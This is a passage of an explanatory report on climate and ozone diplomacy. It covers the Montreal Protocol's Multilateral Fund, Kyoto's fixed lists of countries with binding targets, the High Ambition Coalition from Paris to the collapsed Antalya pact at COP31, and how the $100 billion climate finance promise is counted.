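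The owner ends up with a factory that complies with the treaty and is about as profitable as before, and the donors have not paid for its growth. But nobody can observe what the factory would have done without the treaty. Its old machines might have needed replacing anyway, in which case part of the $1.5 million is not an extra cost of complying. The committee settles such cases by negotiation and by rules of thumb, which is why the word "agreed" matters. The fund's technical advisers still take 15% off their estimates for manufacturing to allow for foreign ownership, an assumption they defended in 2026 as "reasonable".

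The fund pays for prevention in developing countries and does not compensate anyone for damage. Neither a farmer with cataracts from ultraviolet light nor a country whose harvests have suffered can claim from it. Developing countries accepted this because the immediate harm they feared was the cost of the treaty itself.

### The money since 1991

The parties adopted budgets totalling about $6.2 billion for 1991 to 2026, or $173 million a year, according to figures from the Multilateral Fund. Every three-year budget from 1994 to 2023 was between $450 million and $573 million, and the 2024–2026 budget was $965 million. The total overstates what donors paid, because a budget can include money left over from the previous one. Approvals are a better guide to what reached recipients. By late 2015 the committee had approved more than $3.0 billion of work, according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition,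 compared with about $3.7 billion in budgets up to the end of 2014. In July 2026 it approved another $111 million for projects in 93 countries and two wider programmes, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

In November 2026, at a meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties agreed on a smaller budget of $695 million for 2027–2029, of which only $360 million is new and $335 million is carried over. AllAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the parties' own expert panel had put the need at $1.23–1.69 billion, so the package covers 41–57% of it. The Ozone Secretariat calls the support "adequate", but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought it did not match real needs.

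Donors had made the case for this outcome in July. The United States and Australia argued that the previous budget had far exceeded what developing countries needed, and New Zealand complained that overestimates leave large sums unspent. Canada, Japan and the EU wanted estimates based on what countries actually consume rather than the maximum the treaty allows. China, Indonesia and others asked for the full amount the experts had identified.

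The donors have a point, since $335 million went unspent and the experts admitted they had been optimistic to assume that 19 developing countries would soon accept the newest set of obligations. But money can also go unspent because projects start slowly, and the surplus is a poor guide to needs over the next three years, when developing countries have to finish phasing out one class of chemicals while cutting back another. Very small countries have a separate complaint. They use little refrigerant but still need customs controls and trained technicians, so they pay far more for each kilogram they avoid.

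### From ozone to climate: the Kigali Amendment

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), used to replace CFCs, also damage ozone, though less, so the parties decided to phase them out too. Industry then turned to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 the use of HFCs was growing by 10–15% a year. That October, after seven years of negotiation, the parties agreed in Kigali to cut HFCs as well, although the treaty's purpose is to protect ozone.

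The amendment gives rich and developing countries different dates, as London did. Rich countries came under limits in 2019 and must cut HFCs by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries, including China, came under limits in 2024 and must cut HFCs by 80% by 2045. A smaller group that includes India starts in 2028 and has until 2047 to reach 85%. The fund pays incremental costs as before, and has approved $174.5 million for first-stage plans in 91 countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The Secretariat expects the full schedule to avoid more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2050, and up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

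According to allAfrica, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment by mid-November 2026. Under it, China and India accepted binding limits on HFCs, a group of greenhouse gases. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had not required any developing country to accept such limits. Reported worldwide HFC production and use peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

Governments report these figures, and atmospheric measurements do not always match them. Scientists measure considerably more HFC-23, a very potent HFC, than countries report emitting. In November the parties asked for more analysis but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations, many of them in the Global South, that would help locate the sources.

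### Why it worked

The fund operated alongside several other advantages, and it's easy to give it credit for them.

One is that a fairly small number of chemical companies, the largest being the American firm DuPont, made most of the world's CFCs. Governments could therefore limit the chemicals at a few factories instead of policing millions of refrigerator owners. The fund had nothing to do with this concentration, which was, if anything, about to weaken as India and China built up their own production. That growth made their membership more valuable.

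Substitutes mattered at least as much as the fund's money. Chemical companies developed most of them for rich markets, under pressure from the treaty and from national bans, and the fund then paid to spread them. It deserves some credit for how quickly factories in developing countries switched, but not for the substitutes themselves. Where no good substitute exists, money has not been enough. Airlines still use halon 1301 to put out fires on aircraft, decades after the parties agreed to end its production.

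The fund also cost little. Its $173 million a year is less than one five-hundredth of the $100 billion a year that rich countries later promised for climate action in developing countries. The rule on incremental costs helped to keep the bill down by excluding growth and foreign owners. But the bill was small mainly because coolants and foams are a small part of any economy, whereas fossil fuels are used throughout it and would cost far more to replace under any accounting rule.

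Trade penalties are the strongest alternative to the fund as an explanation for why India and China joined. The 1987 treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it to stop producers from moving there, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. The parties still use trade penalties, and in 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs with other members, the first suspension of its kind.

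The penalties existed for three years before the fund did, and India and China stayed out throughout, so the penalties were not enough on their own. They would have hurt more as membership grew, however. The London decision to end CFC production in rich countries also gave both governments a new reason to join, since staying out would have left them with a technology that their trading partners were abandoning. The fund, the stricter targets and the announcements all came within days of each other, and no country offers a clean comparison for isolating the fund's effect. Still, India and China had named a fund as their condition the year before, and both moved toward joining once they had it. Their membership is the strongest evidence that the fund made a difference. Rich countries, which used most of the world's CFCs in 1987, made their own cuts without help from it.

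## Kyoto: binding duties for rich countries only

Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992, borrowing from the ozone agreement they had reached in London two years earlier. The convention commits rich countries to pay the "agreed full incremental costs" of climate measures in developing countries (United Nations, 1992). How much developing countries do depends on that money and on access to technology. According to the United Nations University, the money went on an interim basis through the Global Environment Facility, which the World Bank ran with two UN agencies. Developing countries did not get a separate fund like the one for ozone.

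Under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities in Article 3, developed countries "should take the lead". The negotiators gave three reasons in the preamble: rich countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, emissions per person in developing countries were still low, and those countries would have to emit more as they escaped poverty.

The ozone treaty had sorted developing countries by their CFC use per person, but the climate negotiators listed countries by name. Annex I listed the 24 members of the OECD, a group of rich economies, along with the European Economic Community, Russia and other formerly communist countries. Annex II listed only the OECD members and the Community, which also had to provide funding. All other countries counted as developing, so South Korea and Qatar had the same status as Bangladesh.

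The first emissions goal was weak even for the listed countries, which were to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The European Community and Japan supported that target, but the United States opposed it, and it became voluntary.

### The Berlin Mandate

At COP1, in Berlin in April 1995, the parties agreed that this was not enough and gave themselves two years to negotiate a protocol with numerical targets. In the same decision, the Berlin Mandate, they ruled out "any new commitments for Parties not included in Annex I".

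Developing countries argued that rich countries had caused the problem, that their own priority was ending poverty, and that they had less money to pay for cuts, as India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1* recounts. The exemption also suited their bloc, because its island states and oil exporters wanted very different things but could agree that neither should have to cut. The small island states proposed that the listed countries cut emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2005, more than the EU's 10%. When ministers called for binding targets a year later, the oil exporters of OPEC, most of them in the same bloc, objected outright.

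*Global Climate Change* (Morrissey, 1996) set out for Congress two objections from American critics. One was competitiveness. If a steel mill in Ohio has to pay for its emissions and a mill in South Korea does not, the Korean mill can undercut it. Production and its emissions may then move abroad, which economists call carbon leakage. The other was that the parties had provided no way for a developing country to move into Annex I as its economy and emissions grew. The American negotiator Timothy Wirth wanted what he called "graduation to compliance".

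Some opponents cared little about which countries had binding duties. The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for some of the largest American companies, urged the US government to oppose any emissions targets.

### Byrd-Hagel and the American exit

On 25 July 1997, less than five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0, according to the Congressional Record, for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. *S. Res. 98* (1997) stated that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that bound the Annex I countries unless developing countries also took on "new specific scheduled commitments to limit or reduce" emissions in the same period. It also opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

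The senators expected developing countries' emissions to overtake those of the OECD as early as 2015, and they called the exemption "environmentally flawed". Their environmental objection was at least partly sincere. Byrd worried in *Statement of Senator Robert C. Byrd* that the protocol would hurt American industry without dealing with a growing danger to the world's environment.

The resolution had no legal force, but a president needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. The Berlin Mandate ruled out what the senators demanded, so no protocol could satisfy both. The Clinton administration planned to take up limits for developing countries after Kyoto.

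In December 1997 the parties agreed in Kyoto that the listed countries would cut their emissions to an average of 5% below 1990 levels over 2008–2012. The American target was 7%. Countries could meet part of their targets by buying other countries' reductions, as the United States had wanted. The administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. In 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it, citing the exemption of China and India and the cost to the economy.

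The protocol could take effect only if ratifying countries accounted for 55% of the listed countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Without the United States, reaching that share depended on Russia, and the protocol did not enter into force until 2005, after Russia ratified it.

Canada had ratified the protocol, but its emissions rose instead of falling by the promised 6%. It announced its withdrawal in 2011 and had left by 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the first period ended. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period, but this penalty did not apply to a country that had left. For the second period, 2013 to 2020, the remaining countries agreed in Doha to an average cut of 18%. Japan and Russia took no new targets. The Doha Amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

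Emissions moved much as the senators had feared. China produced about 14% of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 1997 and close to 30% in 2018. De Silva and Tenreyro (2021), in *Climate-Change Pledges, Actions and Outcomes*, trace the growth in world emissions mainly to Asia, above all China. By their figures, the share of world emissions from East Asia and the Pacific rose from 13.7% in 1970 to 40.5% in 2018, while the share from the EU and Britain fell from 26.6% to 9.1%.

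### What the targets achieved

The UN climate secretariat reported that emissions from the countries with targets were 22% below 1990 levels in the first period, against a target of 5%. But the economies of Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours collapsed soon after 1990. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, so it had a huge surplus of allowances it could sell without cutting emissions. Critics called this surplus "hot air".

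A fair test of Kyoto compares the countries' emissions with what they would have been without it, which nobody can observe. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, estimated those emissions by building a synthetic version of each country. Her "synthetic Germany", for example, is a weighted average of countries without targets that together resemble Germany in income, industry and population. She found that the protocol had lowered emissions by about 7% in the industrialised countries that ratified it. Two earlier studies of large groups of countries, including Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso (2015), *Did the Kyoto Protocol fail?*, found a reduction of 7–8%.

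Almer and Winkler, in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, used a similar method but looked at countries one by one, and found "very little evidence" of any reduction by the major emitters with targets. In Climate Foresight's interview *Yes, it was a success*, Maamoun said this difference explains much of the disagreement, because Kyoto was a collective effort and its effect shows in the group. There is also a statistical reason, which is that a country's emissions can differ from those of its artificial twin by several percent for reasons unrelated to the treaty, and these errors partly cancel out in an average over many countries. Both results can therefore be right, but the average does not show which countries cut their emissions.

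The most recent estimate is larger. *International environment agreements and emissions reduction* (Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari, 2026) found about 9% lower emissions after ratification and no clear effect from the Doha Amendment. But it counted every country that ratified, including China, which had no target, so it is less informative about the effect of targets. De Silva and Tenreyro examined targets separately. They found that countries that signed the Kyoto Protocol or the later Copenhagen Accord cut emissions compared with countries that did not, and that those with numerical targets cut further, though several missed them.

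Governments already inclined to cut emissions may have been more willing to accept targets, and matching countries on income and population does not fully remove that bias. The case for a real effect is stronger where researchers can identify the policy responsible. The EU set up a carbon market, in which companies need a permit for each ton they emit, partly to meet its Kyoto target. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, estimate that the market cut emissions by about 1.2 billion tons between 2008 and 2016, almost half of the reduction EU governments had promised under Kyoto, even though permits were cheap.

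Some of the emissions cut at home may have moved abroad. In 2012 the economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found that countries with targets cut their domestic emissions by about 7% but imported more carbon in the goods they bought, so the emissions caused by their consumption did not fall.

Even a real cut of 7% was small compared with the growth in emissions elsewhere. If the EU and Britain emitted 7% less in 2018 than they would have without Kyoto, they avoided emitting about 260 million tons that year. Annual emissions in East Asia and the Pacific grew by slightly more than that in an average year between 1970 and 2018.

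### Differentiation or fixed lists

Giving developing countries easier terms was probably not a mistake in itself, since the ozone treaty also did so and the United States ratified it. But the ozone treaty gave them a ten-year delay, while Kyoto's exemption had no end date.

There was a good case for exempting China in 1997, when its emissions per person were low. By 2018 the average person in East Asia and the Pacific emitted 6.6 tons of carbon dioxide, almost the same as the 6.8 tons in the EU and Britain. A rule based on income or emissions per person would eventually have brought China under limits, but Kyoto listed the countries with binding limits by name, so China stayed exempt as its emissions rose.

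The parties could add a country to Annex I only with that country's consent, and joining brought duties with no reward. The UNFCCC's 1997 *Amendments to the list in Annex I to the Convention* replaced Czechoslovakia with its two successor states and added a few small European states, including Monaco and Liechtenstein. Turkey later got itself removed from Annex II, the list of countries that must provide funding.

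Even a country that volunteered for a binding target could not take one on. Belarus was in Annex I but had no Kyoto target, and in 2006 the parties agreed to give it one. Three-quarters of them, about 144 countries, then had to ratify the change. The United Nations' *Amendment to Annex B of the Kyoto Protocol* (2006) records 30 acceptances, so the target never took effect.

Better lists would probably not have kept the United States in, however. The Senate's wording allowed developing countries lighter duties, such as a limit on the growth of their emissions, but those duties had to start in the same period, which ruled out a ten-year delay like the one for ozone. The senators' second condition, no serious harm to the economy, was also harder to meet for fossil fuels than for refrigerants. The fixed lists did harm later, when they kept China, by then the largest emitter, outside the targets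 and gave countries such as Japan a reason not to renew theirs.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, all countries set their own targets. AirClim (2025), a Swedish environmental group, points out that these targets are not legally binding and mostly concern emissions in a single year, such as 2030. Kyoto limited total emissions over a whole period, so a country could not emit freely for years and then cut at the end.

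### The levy on carbon credits

Kyoto included one direct link between preventing future warming and helping people cope with present warming. Under its Clean Development Mechanism, projects in developing countries earned a credit for each ton of emissions they cut. A rich country or company could buy these credits and count them toward its own target. *Operationalising the Kyoto Protocol's Adaptation Fund* (Abdullah and Jallow, 2006) explains that 2% of the credits went to a fund for adaptation in vulnerable developing countries.

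If a wind farm in India replaced coal power and avoided 100,000 tons of carbon dioxide, its owners received 98,000 credits and the Adaptation Fund received 2,000, which the World Bank sold on the fund's behalf. Those 2,000 credits brought in €30,000 at €15 each, or €800 at 40 cents each.

The price of credits fell from more than €20 in 2008 to less than €1 by the end of 2012. The main buyers were companies in the EU's carbon market. The recession cut their emissions, projects (many of them in China) kept producing new credits, and the EU restricted which credits it would accept. The United States, which might have been the largest buyer, was outside the protocol. The levy raised a little over $200 million, not much more than the ozone fund's average budget for one year. The Adaptation Fund has since relied mainly on voluntary contributions from governments.

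The levy's great advantage was that no parliament had to vote for the money each year. But the fund's income depended on how many credits rich countries wanted, not on how much adaptation poor countries needed. When rich countries' demand for emission cuts weakened, the money for coping with the resulting damage fell too. The Indian Centre for Science and Environment's *Article 11* criticized the levy for taxing projects that promote sustainable development. In the first period, rich countries paid no such levy when they traded allowances among themselves.

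The Paris Agreement's own credit market is to give the fund 5% of its credits. In 2018 the parties decided that the fund would stop serving Kyoto once that income became available, but they still had to settle how to govern it. At COP30, in 2025, they failed again to agree on this because they disputed who should sit on the board and whether to use Kyoto's or Paris's terms for groups of countries. *Putting pledges into practice*, from the London research institute IIED, reports that the delay kept money from waiting projects.

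Countries reached agreement in Antalya in November 2026. The fund will serve only the Paris Agreement, under a new 17-member board on which developing countries keep their majority, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. The new levy takes a larger share than the old one, but it is also paid in credits, so the fund's income will still rise and fall with their price.

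## Alliances between rich and vulnerable states: Paris 2015 and Antalya 2026

After governments failed in Copenhagen in 2009 to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, they set a deadline of the end of 2015 for an agreement that would apply to every country. This changed which alliances were useful. The small island states, the EU and the United States all wanted the large developing countries to limit their emissions too, while several of the islands' partners in the G77 and China did not. But the islands also wanted money and some recognition of their losses, which rich countries were reluctant to give.

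### How the High Ambition Coalition formed

Around mid-2015, Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, began to gather ministers from rich and developing countries for private meetings. His country is a Pacific state of about 50,000 people, most of whom live only a couple of metres above the sea. The ministers looked for demands they could all support, without trying to agree on everything. They settled on a legally binding agreement, a long-term goal in line with the science, new national targets every five years and a common system for tracking what countries did. They also wanted the agreement to mention 1.5°C.

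The ministers went public as the High Ambition Coalition on 8 December 2015, in the second week of COP21 in Paris. The same day, the EU announced an alliance with 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific states and promised them €475 million for climate action up to 2020. The United States joined the coalition a day later. Brazil, which usually negotiated alongside China, India and South Africa, joined on 11 December, but China and India stayed out.

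The coalition said it had more than 100 members, a number it reached by counting whole groups, since the EU's 28 countries and the 79 others already made 107. It still appeared at a useful moment, because France, as chair of the conference, had to judge in those last days which wording could pass. On 12 December de Brum and his allies walked into the hall together, and that evening the parties adopted the Paris Agreement.

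### The Paris bargain

Governments had previously aimed to keep warming below 2°C, a limit the islands considered too high for low-lying atolls to survive. In Paris they agreed to hold it "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The islands won this change despite opposition from inside their own bloc. Earlier in the conference, Saudi Arabia had stopped the parties from endorsing an expert review that favoured the lower limit.

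The 1.5°C aim required little of the rich countries at the time. No country had to change its national target, even though the targets submitted pointed to warming closer to 3°C. The aim mattered more later, because the parties also asked the UN's climate science panel to study the new limit. The panel reported in 2018 that meeting it would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reaching net zero around 2050. Many governments then adopted net zero by 2050 as a goal.

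The islands' other gain was Article 8, which deals with loss and damage separately from adaptation. Rich countries had preferred to treat it as part of adaptation, partly because they feared that a separate article would lead to lawsuits. John Kerry, the US Secretary of State, said that Congress would never accept an agreement that gave injured countries a legal remedy. The United States therefore accepted the article on the condition that it "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation", which the parties wrote into paragraph 51 of the decision adopting the agreement.

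Paragraph 51 is narrower than it looks. It blocks claims based on Article 8 but does not mention claims under general international law. It is also part of the conference's decision, not the treaty that countries ratified, although lawyers use such decisions to interpret a treaty. Several Pacific states, including the Marshall Islands, declared when they joined the agreement that they were not giving up any rights under general international law. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that the climate treaties do not displace the ordinary rules on state responsibility, under which a country that breaks its obligations may owe compensation. The opinion is not binding, and a country seeking money would still have to bring a case before a court with jurisdiction over the state it was suing.

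The EU and the United States also got an agreement under which China and India set targets and report on them. The US Senate had objected to Kyoto because it set no targets for those countries. Article 8 itself did not require any country to pay.

### Did the coalition divide the G77?

Critics accused the coalition of splitting the developing countries when they most needed to stay together. The G77 and China has more than 130 members, and a small state that negotiates outside it has little bargaining power over finance. The coalition's main demands did not include finance. Its rich members could also present China and India as the obstacles to an ambitious deal, although both emitted far less per person than the United States and no rich member had a target consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C.

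De Brum answered that the coalition was not a negotiating bloc. Its developing members stayed in the G77 and kept to its positions on finance. The G77 had never had a common position on temperature for the coalition to break, since its members included both Saudi Arabia and the Marshall Islands.

This reply is convincing on temperature but less so on finance. The islands got the temperature aim they wanted without leaving the G77, and the larger bloc would probably not have won it for them. But the ministers who allied with de Brum made no comparable concession on finance, and the rich countries mostly extended a promise they had already made.

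### The last days of COP31

By 2026 the argument had moved from temperature limits to coal, oil and gas. At COP28 in Dubai in 2023, the parties agreed for the first time to transition away from fossil fuels. Two years later, at COP30 in Brazil, more than 80 countries asked for a roadmap. The final text did not include one, but the EU accepted it anyway. Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, defended that choice while expressing "profound concerns" in his *Statement from Minister O'Brien on the outcome of COP30*. Brazil took up the roadmap as its own voluntary initiative. In the European Parliament's *COP30 outcome*, the Dutch member Mohammed Chahim warned that the EU was becoming isolated and urgently needed to build coalitions.

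On 9 November 2026, as COP31 opened, the EU and 77 African, Caribbean and Pacific states issued a joint statement, as they had in 2015. According to The Brussels Times' *EU and global South coalition call for urgent climate action before COP31* (2026), they promised to cooperate in areas including adaptation, access to finance and clean electricity.

Turkey hosted the conference and Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, ran the negotiations. Bowen wanted a "cover decision", a political statement that sums up a conference, in addition to the decisions on each agenda item. The proposed Antalya Pact at first included the transition away from fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia and other oil producers objected, and later versions referred to the Dubai agreement without naming fossil fuels, according to allAfrica (2026). On Friday 20 November, the last scheduled day, countries "roundly rejected" a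 draft, The Irish Times' *Cop31* (2026) reports.

The fullest account of the next two days comes from Third World Network, an advocacy group that generally sides with the large developing-country blocs. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) relies on unnamed sources for what happened in closed meetings. By Saturday evening, they write, delegates had seen no new texts since Thursday, and several developing-country groups complained that nobody had consulted them. The EU and a few small island states and least developed countries, acting as the High Ambition Coalition, then told the conference's leaders that they would reject any outcome without the fossil fuel roadmap.

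A second delegation went to see the Australians soon afterwards. It included negotiators from the Arab Group and the Like-minded Developing Countries (which include China, India and Saudi Arabia), but also from the least developed countries and the small island states. They asked Bowen's team to leave out anything that lacked consensus, and some said they could not accept a decision that mentioned voluntary initiatives at all. The G77 and China took much the same message to the Turkish presidency, though Panama dissented. One delegate called the EU hypocritical for wanting to end fossil fuels while turning to Africa for gas.

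The final draft, released in the early hours of Sunday 22 November, would have had countries reaffirm the 1.5°C aim while acknowledging that the world expects to exceed it in the coming years. According to *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026), by 2035 electricity was to supply 35% of the energy that people and industry use, and carbon capture was to grow to billions of tons a year. The draft did not settle how to deliver more money for adaptation. Some critics suspected that the emphasis on carbon capture, without any mention of fossil fuels, was meant to let countries go on burning them, according to *COP31 climate change conference* (European Parliament Research, 2026).

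That morning O'Brien, who spoke for the EU because Ireland held its rotating presidency, and the EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, advised the other European ministers to refuse, and they agreed. The UK, Panama and several island states refused too, and a last-minute compromise failed. When the closing session resumed in the afternoon, the organisers were worried that too many delegates had already flown home. Turkey's environment minister, Murat Kurum, declared adopted the items that had consensus and left the pact out. The COP was the longest ever held and the first since 2009 to end without an overall agreement.

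### Who blocked the pact?

Chatterjee and Kung blame EU brinkmanship. They report that many developing countries said in the closing session that they would have adopted the pact despite its weak finance and its failure to deal with trade measures such as the EU's carbon tax on imports. Chatterjee and Kung think the text already favoured the EU's priorities and that the EU overreached by insisting on one phrase.

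O'Brien gave the Irish parliament the opposite account three days later, in a speech that VoterConnect.ie's *COP31* (2026) reproduces. He said the EU had been flexible on "almost all points but one" and was not the obstacle. He argued that endorsing the draft would have meant going backwards, because it did not even acknowledge the need to move away from fossil fuels, which governments had accepted in Dubai.

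The Marshall Islands had its own reasons for refusing to join the consensus. Ledua's *Marshall Islands refuses to join consensus at COP31* (2026) reports that its envoy, the poet Kathy Jetñil-Kijiner, told the closing session that accepting the text would be "a betrayal to the Marshallese people". Like the EU, she objected over oil and gas, but she also complained that her country's partners had come "with empty hands" and offered it "next to nothing", and said the islands had been let down "on all sides". EcoPortal's *Los estados insulares dan por insuficiente el texto de la COP31* (2026) reports that the Alliance of Small Island States also found the text inadequate, even though some of its members had argued on Saturday night against forcing the issue.

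The number of countries that refused the draft is also disputed. The European Parliament's researchers write that more than 130 parties did so. Chatterjee and Kung reply that the claim of 130 countries "fell flat", because groups with more than 100 developing countries did not support the EU's demand. The convention has only 198 parties, so both claims cannot be true of the same demand, but they may refer to different ones. allAfrica describes the 130 as countries that wanted to reaffirm the Dubai language, while Chatterjee and Kung are writing about support for putting the voluntary roadmap into the decision. A government could want to reaffirm the Dubai language, oppose including the roadmap and still be willing to sign a text with neither. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), a detailed record by specialist journalists, reports that the EU, the UK and "several climate-vulnerable nations" rejected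 the pact, which suggests that far fewer than 130 were ready to block it.

Saudi Arabia and its allies, including Russia, refused any text that mentioned fossil fuels as firmly as the EU refused any text that did not. Whether the EU was reckless depends on what is taken as the starting point. If it is the Dubai agreement, the oil exporters were undoing something settled. If the parties were starting afresh, the EU was demanding an addition it knew others would refuse. The EU has a stronger case on the Dubai wording, which every party had already approved, than on the roadmap, which lacked that approval.

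### Why Paris held and Antalya did not

In Paris, each side of the coalition could give the other something it wanted. The islands lent moral weight to a deal that covered China and India, and in return got their temperature aim and an article on loss and damage. In Antalya the rich members had much less to give. *EU rejects COP31 decision, citing failure to address science and fossil fuels* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the EU signed a €25 million contribution to the fund for loss and damage and said that it and its member states had provided €32.3 billion in public climate finance in 2025. But negotiators could not agree on how to measure or deliver a promised tripling of adaptation finance, according to *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31* (Paul, 2026). African governments, for whom adaptation finance was a priority, had little reason to take risks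 for the EU's fossil fuel language. The United States, an important member of the coalition in 2015, had left the Paris Agreement by 2026.

Reaffirming the 1.5°C aim, the islands' main gain from Paris, was also worth less to them than winning it had been. The UN Environment Programme had concluded before COP31 that the world could no longer avoid passing 1.5°C, at least for a time.

Both conferences required consensus, because the parties have never agreed on a voting rule for such decisions. In Paris, blocking consensus would have destroyed a whole treaty. In Antalya, the pact was separate from the decisions on the Adaptation Fund, national adaptation plans and other matters, which the parties adopted the same weekend. Rejecting the pact therefore had few practical consequences for either side, and the poorest countries would miss little in the text itself.

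After the collapse, the EU began to press for an overhaul of the summits, according to Euronews' *EU pushes to overhaul UN climate summits after COP31 collapse* (2026). But voting might not have saved the pact. The ozone treaty's rule requires two-thirds of the parties, or 132 of the climate convention's 198, and a majority among developing countries. Under that rule, the fossil fuel roadmap would have failed if Chatterjee and Kung's count is even roughly right. A text without fossil fuels would also have failed if the EU's claim of 130 opponents is roughly right. Changing how the parties make decisions also requires consensus. They failed to agree on that item in Antalya and moved it to the agenda for COP32 in Addis Ababa.

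Countries that could not get what they wanted in the formal talks made agreements outside them. About 80 joined Turkey's pledge on the 35% electricity target, including the EU, although the pledge does not require the electricity to be clean. Growing groups of countries are backing roadmaps for moving away from fossil fuels, and Ireland and Tuvalu plan to jointly host a conference on this. Saudi Arabia cannot veto anything there, but it does not have to attend, and the rich countries that do attend are not obliged to pay the islands for their losses.

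## The $100 billion promise and the split between mitigation and adaptation

Rich countries made their climate finance promise at the Copenhagen conference in 2009 and extended it in Paris. On 16 December 2009, with the Copenhagen talks close to failure, Ethiopia's prime minister, Meles Zenawi, speaking for African governments, asked for $100 billion a year by 2020, at least half of it for adaptation. The next day Hillary Clinton, then US Secretary of State, said the United States would help raise that sum if every major economy acted on its emissions and let others check the results. She mainly meant China, which was resisting outside checks.

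About two dozen leaders wrote the $100 billion promise into the Copenhagen Accord but did not reserve half of it for adaptation. Bolivia, Sudan, Tuvalu and a few others blocked the full conference from adopting the accord. A year later, in Cancún, the parties adopted the goal over Bolivia's objection and created the Green Climate Fund to handle some of the money.

The wording gave governments wide discretion over what to count. The money could come from public budgets, development banks, private investors or "alternative sources". Nobody decided whether a loan should count in full, although the borrower pays it back. The accord called an earlier instalment of $30 billion, for 2010–2012, "new and additional", without explaining what it should be additional to. A government that spends $1 billion a year on aid could therefore raise its climate finance by moving $200 million from schools to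 flood defences, without giving developing countries any more money than before.

Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update*, a methodology note for Oxfam, that the parties still have no agreed definition of what counts as climate finance. The ozone treaty at least gave a committee the power to decide what an incremental cost was.

### Counting to $100 billion

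The OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013‑2024* is the nearest thing to an official count. It adds up four kinds of money: direct government grants and loans, the part of development banks' and climate funds' spending that rich members' contributions support, export credits, and private investment that public money helped bring in. If a state-owned bank lends $20 million to a solar farm and commercial banks then lend $50 million that they would not otherwise have lent, all $70 million can count.

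The total was just over $52 billion in 2013 and only $83.3 billion in 2020, the deadline year. It was $89.6 billion in 2021 and passed the target in 2022, two years late, at $115.9 billion. It then rose to $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024, the latest year with figures.

Climate finance rose between 2023 and 2024 even though direct government finance fell from $50.2 billion to $43.9 billion, according to Eurodad's *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans*. Private investment rose from $22.9 billion to $30.6 billion over the same period. Two-thirds of the public money in 2024 came as loans. Low-income countries received 7% of the total, according to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*.

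According to OECD figures, adaptation's share rose from 17% in 2016 to a peak of 34% in 2020, then fell to about 25% in 2023 and 2024. In 2024, $34.7 billion went to adaptation, $86.9 billion to mitigation and $15.1 billion to projects that served both. One reason for the imbalance is that a solar farm can repay a loan by selling electricity, while a sea wall earns no revenue. allAfrica's *COP 31 Draft Puts 120 Billion Adaptation Finance Target On The Table* (2026) reports that Catherine Koffman, the Green Climate Fund's director for Africa, made much the same point in Antalya.

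### What a loan is worth

Kowalzig and colleagues estimate that climate finance for 2024 was worth only $32.5–44.5 billion, between a quarter and a third of the official total. They leave out private investment and export credits, which removes $35 billion. They count only part of a project for which climate is a secondary aim, such as a new road with better drainage. The largest reduction comes from counting only the part of a loan that the lender gives away, known as its grant equivalent.

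Suppose a European government lends $100 million to a lower-middle-income country for 20 years at 2% interest. The borrower pays back about $6.1 million a year, or $122 million in all, and the lender reports $100 million of climate finance. The loan's grant equivalent is $100 million minus the value today of the repayments. If the lender borrows at 4% and an accountant adds one point for the risk of default, the discount rate is 5% and the repayments are worth $76 million today. The grant equivalent, the amount the lender has given away, is therefore $24 million.

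When the OECD calculates grant equivalents for aid statistics, it uses a higher discount rate of 7% for such countries. This makes the repayments worth less and raises the gift to $35 million. The gap is similar for real loans. For the average $100 million low-interest loan from one government to another in 2024, Kowalzig and colleagues calculate a gift of $34.2 million by their own method and $47.9 million by the OECD's. Some loans contain no gift at all. Kowalzig and colleagues estimate that Japan could expect a small profit on the market-rate climate loans it made in 2023.

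They accept that the official totals follow the rules rich countries agreed to use. The face value of a loan also better measures what a country can build, because $100 million borrowed cheaply still pays for a $100 million sea wall. But it is a poor measure of who pays, since the borrower in the example bears $76 million of the cost. Oxfam's estimate depends on debatable choices, such as giving loan guarantees no value, but the choice of interest rate matters less than it once did. Even with the OECD's rates, Kowalzig and colleagues get only $36.6–49.3 billion.

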